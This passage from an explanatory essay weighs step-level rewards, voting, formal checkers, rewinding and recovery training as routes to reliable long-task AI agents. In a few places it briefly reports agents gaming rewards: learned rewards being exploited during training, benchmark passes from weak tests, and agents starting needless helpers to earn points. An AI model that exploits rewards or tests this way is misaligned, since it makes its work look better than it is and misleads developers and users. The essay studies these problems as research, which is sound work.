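To see how reliable this is, suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If w votes went to the wrong answer, then w + k went to the right one, and the sequence has probability

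pʷ⁺ᵏ × (1 − p)ʷ

Swapping right and wrong in every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability

pʷ × (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ

The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as probable as the second, whatever w is. Every sequence that ends well has exactly one such mirror image, so these are also the overall odds that the right answer wins. The probability that the vote settles a step correctly is therefore

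1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and a task with s steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power s. If each vote is 99% reliable, every additional vote of lead multiplies the odds by 99. A lead of 3 leaves about one wrong step in 970,000, and a lead of 4 leaves one in 96 million. The table gives the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves.

| Lead required | Each vote 90% reliable | Each vote 99% reliable | Each vote 99.9% reliable |
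|---|---|---|---|
| 2 votes | practically 0% | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | practically 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | practically 0% | 98.9% | over 99.99% |
| 8 votes | 97.6% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

This kind of reliability takes few votes per step. The average is about k/(2p − 1), where k is the required lead and p is the probability that a single vote is correct, so a lead of 4 at 99% accuracy takes just over four votes. At that accuracy, a task 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger. GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error per 1,000 moves when its answers were short, so Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of 3.

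MAKER uses no judge or reward, and nobody trained the model for the puzzle. The vote comes before each move, so the same method could help prevent errors in steps that an agent can't undo, such as emailing a heat-pump supplier.

### What voting requires

Someone has to know how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues put the complete strategy into every call, so their experiment tests whether models can carry out a known plan. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. The steps must be small, because a model that is 99% reliable on one move would almost never get 1,000 moves in a row right, and its votes on the whole sequence would hardly ever match. In a preliminary experiment, models also voted on how to break up multiplication problems. With enough votes, they solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

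Smaller pieces don't always help, though. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compares five ways of dividing the work of determining value-added tax. The two broadest divisions produced 49 and 56 wrong results, the two intermediate ones 34 each, and the finest 46. Under the finest division, 39 of the 46 wrong results began at the last step, where one worker had to reconcile everyone else's records, as also happens at the end of a market report.

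Voting also works only when answers can match. Ten attempts to copy a figure from a yearbook can agree exactly, whereas ten drafts of a paragraph on the German heat pump market will all differ. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which would bring back a learned judge, though for an easier task. For some steps, agreement is the wrong test. If seven of ten attempts propose the same web search, that search is the most obvious but may not be the most useful.

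Finally, errors must not coincide, but some did even in the Hanoi puzzle. At move 10,241, MAKER needed 18 votes, far more than at any other move. The position listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and several answers mistook the first disk listed on one peg, 14, for the top disk, which was 2. This is much like misreading a column in a table. Luckily, the wrong answers recorded the resulting position in two different ways, which split their votes.

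Meyerson and colleagues reduced such coincidences by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate rose to around 10% in answers longer than about 700 tokens, because a model whose reasoning had become confused tended to repeat itself.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a puzzle where voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, a player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping. The model o4-mini got most moves right almost every time, but in versions with 168 moves or more, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by 3 votes lowers the chance of choosing the right move to 23%, and requiring a lead of 10 lowers it to less than 2%. One such move is enough to ruin the task, however reliable the others are.

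Voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76% on the 143-move version, but only from 0% to 16% on the 168-move version. Pushkin and Abbé improved on this by having the model look ahead whenever its votes disagreed. It worked out the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before, then voted on the move that these sequences had in common. A wrong move often led to a contradiction soon afterwards, which gave the model a chance to correct it. Success rose to 100% on the 143-move version and 56% on the 168-move version. The method still accepts a wrong move if all the initial votes agree on it.

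Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had trouble with mostly different moves, so a mixed group of models might do better, except on mistakes they share.

### Steps that a program can check

Unlike a vote, which shows only what models usually answer, a proof assistant checks whether each step is valid. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. If each line had independently had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected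 error, the chance of a flawless proof would have been about one in 24 million.

Lean rejects invalid steps and lets the model try again, so Claude didn't have to be that reliable. In best-of-N selection, a judge that accepts some bad work limits how reliable the result can be. An exact checker removes that limit because it accepts no bad work. A model that proves a lemma in 1% of its attempts has a 99% chance of proving it within 459 attempts.

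The checker doesn't measure progress. Five days after the first version of the proof, a second one of only 76,000 lines appeared, which Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean accepts both, though the first is over 200 times as long. Lean doesn't identify which of many valid steps will help a mathematician or a model finish a proof, so that judgment has to come from training or from people. The proof also doesn't show whether Claude's training included step rewards, so it is evidence about checking work in progress, not about how to train an agent.

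Software has weaker checks. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and tests run the code on selected cases. This feedback helps software agents recover from mistakes, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench came from weak tests or leaked training data.

Exact checks can also supply step rewards without a learned model. *Tev* (2026), from Adobe Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, describes 1,170 environments for long tasks, each with a verifiable measure of progress. The training method rewards each step based on the change in this measure, apparently a form of potential-based shaping. According to *Tev*, this made some previously intractable tasks trainable.

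*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives an example of what such rewards add. An agent failed one terminal task at the start of training and again after 40 and 80 training steps, so the outcome reward was the same each time. But the share of work stages that passed a check rose from two in eight to four in seven and then five in six. After 120 training steps, the agent solved the task. This is a single case, chosen as an illustration, but it shows that a step reward doesn't have to come from a learned model.

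A program could recalculate every growth rate in the heat-pump report and compare every copied figure with its source, but it could not determine whether "annual sales" should mean units shipped or units installed.

### Training on final results

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case against PRMs. Its developers argued that steps are hard to define and judge. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, they also argued that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires a separate pipeline for retraining the reward model. They had tried PRMs only in the early stages of the project. They gave up on a tree search too, because the value model meant to guide it was hard to train.

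The objection to learned step rewards applies to any learned reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. R1 avoided this problem because rules could check its answers. The paper expects slower progress on tasks without a reliable reward, and it found no large improvement over DeepSeek's earlier V3 model in software engineering. A market report has no answer key, so a developer who gave up PRMs would still need a model or a person to score the finished report, and the agent could learn to exploit that score too.

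*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also argues that a model trained on outcome rewards can learn to correct itself, while rewarding every step might penalize the detours it learns from. It concedes that outcome rewards may not be enough for subjective tasks.

It is hard to say how the leading developers train their models now. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its reasoning models o1 and o3, according to the same guide. Developers that publish their models' weights have revealed more, and their 2026 reports describe several kinds of training signal besides the final result.

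The simplest alternative to a learned step reward is a penalty that a program can calculate. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes agents that lost reward for tool calls that were malformed, repeated, or addressed to a tool that didn't exist. During training, the net reward of its agent for office-type knowledge work rose from 58.9% to 80.2%. The task score alone rose from 69.3% to 80.3%, so only about half of the gain in net reward came from doing the tasks better, and the rest came from avoiding penalties.

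Moonshot used temporary signals for Kimi K2.5, in which a main agent hands out work to others. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains, the main agent's reward was

r = r_perf + λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish

where r_perf is the result of the task, r_parallel rewards a real gain in speed from working in parallel, and r_finish rewards getting all the helpers to finish. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end the agent trained only on results. This keeps the agent from earning points by starting needless helpers.

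One developer does reward individual turns by judgement. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes rubrics that score how accurate each tool call is and how much information each turn adds. Combining these scores with outcome rewards reduced recurrent errors and improved results. But the model is small, and its developers limited this training to relatively easy tasks with short runs, because training on these was more stable and produced larger gains.

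Two other reports leave the question open. *GLM-5* (2026) says that the previous model's agents learned from outcomes and that the new training aims to improve planning and self-correction, but its summary of the method doesn't specify a step reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate expert models, including one for agent tasks, that DeepSeek trained with GRPO and "reward models tailored to specific success criteria". It isn't clear whether these reward models score steps or only results.

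DeepSeek then combined the experts by *on-policy distillation*, in which a single student model generates text and learns to match the experts' probabilities for it. The training loss amounts to giving each token the reward

log(π_expert / π_student)

which has the same form as the implicit step rewards described earlier. The final model thus does learn from a detailed signal that comes from other models. The signal passes on what the experts already know, though, and doesn't independently judge whether a step was right.

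These disclosures don't show that developers have returned to PRMs or that outcomes alone are enough. Researchers seem to doubt that outcomes are enough. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers and found that, in both training and evaluation, outcome-only signals become less informative as tasks get longer, and researchers replace them with signals for individual steps.

### What longer tasks show about outcome training

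METR estimates that the length of task agents complete half the time doubled every 131 days. At that rate, it would have grown more than thirtyfold between R1's release in January 2025 and November 2026. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the risk per minute of work would have fallen by the same factor. Rahman and colleagues cite a slower estimate, in which the length of task agents complete unsupervised doubles about twice a year. On either estimate, developers' methods cut error rates a great deal, and at least some developers relied mainly on outcome rewards.

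Outcome training does not deserve all the credit for this. Models also got larger, and some developers may use step rewards that they have not disclosed. The software that runs tools, stores notes and retries failed actions, which Chen and colleagues call the *harness*, matters too. They report that the same model completes longer tasks with a better harness.

The trend also does not show that agents will become highly reliable. Even if it continued, agents would need about two more years to get from 50% to 99% success on tasks of the same length, and outcome training would have fewer failures to learn from as they improved. Most of the tasks used to measure the trend also have results that a program can score, so they provide little evidence about the heat-pump report.

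### Going back to an earlier point

An agent can also become more reliable by repairing more of its mistakes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents software that saves the agent's history and the files in its workspace at every decision. When the agent concludes it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point to return to. The software restores the history and files from that point and adds a summary of what went wrong, so the agent can try something else.

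They tested this on 82 engineering assignments, each with five to 12 requirements that programs check in a fixed order. After each submission, the agent saw which requirement it had failed first. The table shows results for GPT-5.4, including versions of the software with one part missing.

| Method | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| Carrying on from the current state | 62.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
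| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the history | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without the summary | 51.2% |

Rewinding removed two thirds of the failures. But rewinding the agent's history without also restoring its files led to worse results than never rewinding, presumably because the history no longer included the changes the agent had made.

In one task, an agent repaired a software library, then ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six deliberately damaged test files. When it carried on, it made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. When it started over, it got the originals back but lost its repairs, and all 26 fresh attempts failed. When it rewound to just before the overwrite, it kept its repairs and finished the task.

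The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%, which removed about a fifth of the failures. Starting over with notes from earlier attempts lowered the success rate to 70.8%.

In all these tests, an outside program told the agent that something was wrong, so the results measure how well the agent repairs errors when it has to do little to detect them. The heat-pump agent could return to the moment before it misread the column, but it would first need a reason to go back. Rewinding also can't undo actions outside the workspace, such as sending an email.

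Other evidence suggests that restoring an earlier state would often not be enough. Wang and colleagues had a language model examine 95 failed runs. It judged that a restore would have been sufficient in 35, and that in 56 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. AgentRewind's summary is meant to prevent this, but the agent can only summarise a mistake it has understood.

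Some consequences also remain after a perfect restore. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) examines changes to an agent's standing instructions. Restoring a saved copy of the instructions returned the agent to its old behaviour, but the changes had already altered the results of 17% of the test tasks beyond normal variation, and the restore did not repair any of those results.

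*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports a perfect score on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of smartphone tasks, for a system that divides up the work, verifies execution and recovers from errors. By the rule of three, a perfect score establishes 99% reliability (with 95% confidence) only if it covers about 300 independent tasks. The result also may not carry over to tasks with less feedback, because the phone's screen shows the agent whether most of its actions worked.

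### Teaching agents to repair their errors

Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, tried to make the agent itself able to recover from its errors. They first used a GPT-5.6 judge to check runs by Qwen3-8B on two tests of tool use. The judge found errors in 84% of runs and in about one step in five. The agent later repaired only 19% of its wrong steps, and it repaired every error in just 14% of the runs that contained any.

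Their training method looks for two signs of trouble: a point where several runs of a task diverged and reached different results, and a loop in which a run repeats itself. A stronger language model then writes a hint about what to reconsider. The system restores the environment near that point, and the agent continues with the hint. If the new run gets a better result than the original, training reinforces the actions that followed the hint. The hint is removed from the text before training so that the agent learns to recover without it.

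The steps of the original runs also get credit from final results. Suppose eight runs begin the same way and four succeed. If four of the eight then open the yearbook, and three of those succeed, the credit for opening it is 75% − 50%, or 25 percentage points. This again compares actions from a shared state, so it works only where runs overlap.

Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 39.6 to 45.4, compared with 41.3 for the same reinforcement learning algorithm without these additions. About half of that difference came from the new way of assigning credit and half from practising recovery. Compared with ordinary training, the share of wrong steps that the agent repaired rose by only 2.5 percentage points, and the share of runs it repaired completely rose by 2.7. The trained agent still failed to repair most of its errors, whereas a very long task requires almost perfect repair.

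Li and Cai use no learned step reward, but the stronger model that writes the hints does examine intermediate steps. It effectively acts as a judge that helps produce better examples without ever giving a score.

### Three claims in one

The claim that agents need learned step rewards contains three separate claims:

1. Long tasks need some check on intermediate steps.
2. In open-ended tasks, a learned model must provide that check.
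3. The check must serve as a reward in training.

The counter-cases bear on them differently.

| Counter-case | Some check is needed | The check must be learned | It must be a training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting (MAKER) | Supports this | Against, where answers can match | Against |
| Exact checks (Lean, compilers, tests) | Supports this | Against, where formal rules exist | Against, for work in progress |
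| Training on outcomes (R1) | Against, at moderate reliability | Hardly tested | Against, at moderate reliability |
| Undoing actions (AgentRewind) | Supports this | Not tested, since programs did the checking | Against |
| Practising repairs (ReflectPO) | Supports this weakly | Not tested, since the tasks were not open-ended | Against, with modest gains |

In principle, an agent can be reliable without checking its steps. If it made only one fatal error in 100,000 steps, it could complete most 1,000-step tasks without checking anything. In practice, the systems with the most reliable long runs all check their steps. GPT-4.1 mini made an error about once every 1,000 moves, so it would have had no realistic chance of solving the million-move puzzle without voting. Outcome training is the only real counterexample, and a doubtful one, because agents trained this way often check their own work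 without being told to.

The strength of the second claim depends on what counts as a "learned" check. Open-ended tasks by definition have no exact check for their steps, so people, votes or language models must do the checking. If any language model with suitable instructions counts as a learned check, the claim is true almost by definition, except for human review and voting. If the model must be specially trained as a judge, the claim is much stronger, and none of the counter-cases settles it. Open-ended tasks also contain many steps that are not open-ended, such as copying a figure or calculating a growth rate. A developer could check those with programs and votes and use a judge only for the other steps. We don't know how much of the risk lies in those other steps, but the misread column suggests that they can include the most damaging errors.

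The third claim has the most evidence against it. MAKER and AgentRewind both made existing models far more reliable without training them, and a learned judge could in principle check steps during a run in the same way. However, neither system was tested on work like the heat-pump report, where nobody can verify the steps exactly. For such work, a developer who trains only on results still needs a learned model or a person to score those results, so giving up step rewards would not remove fallible judgement from training.
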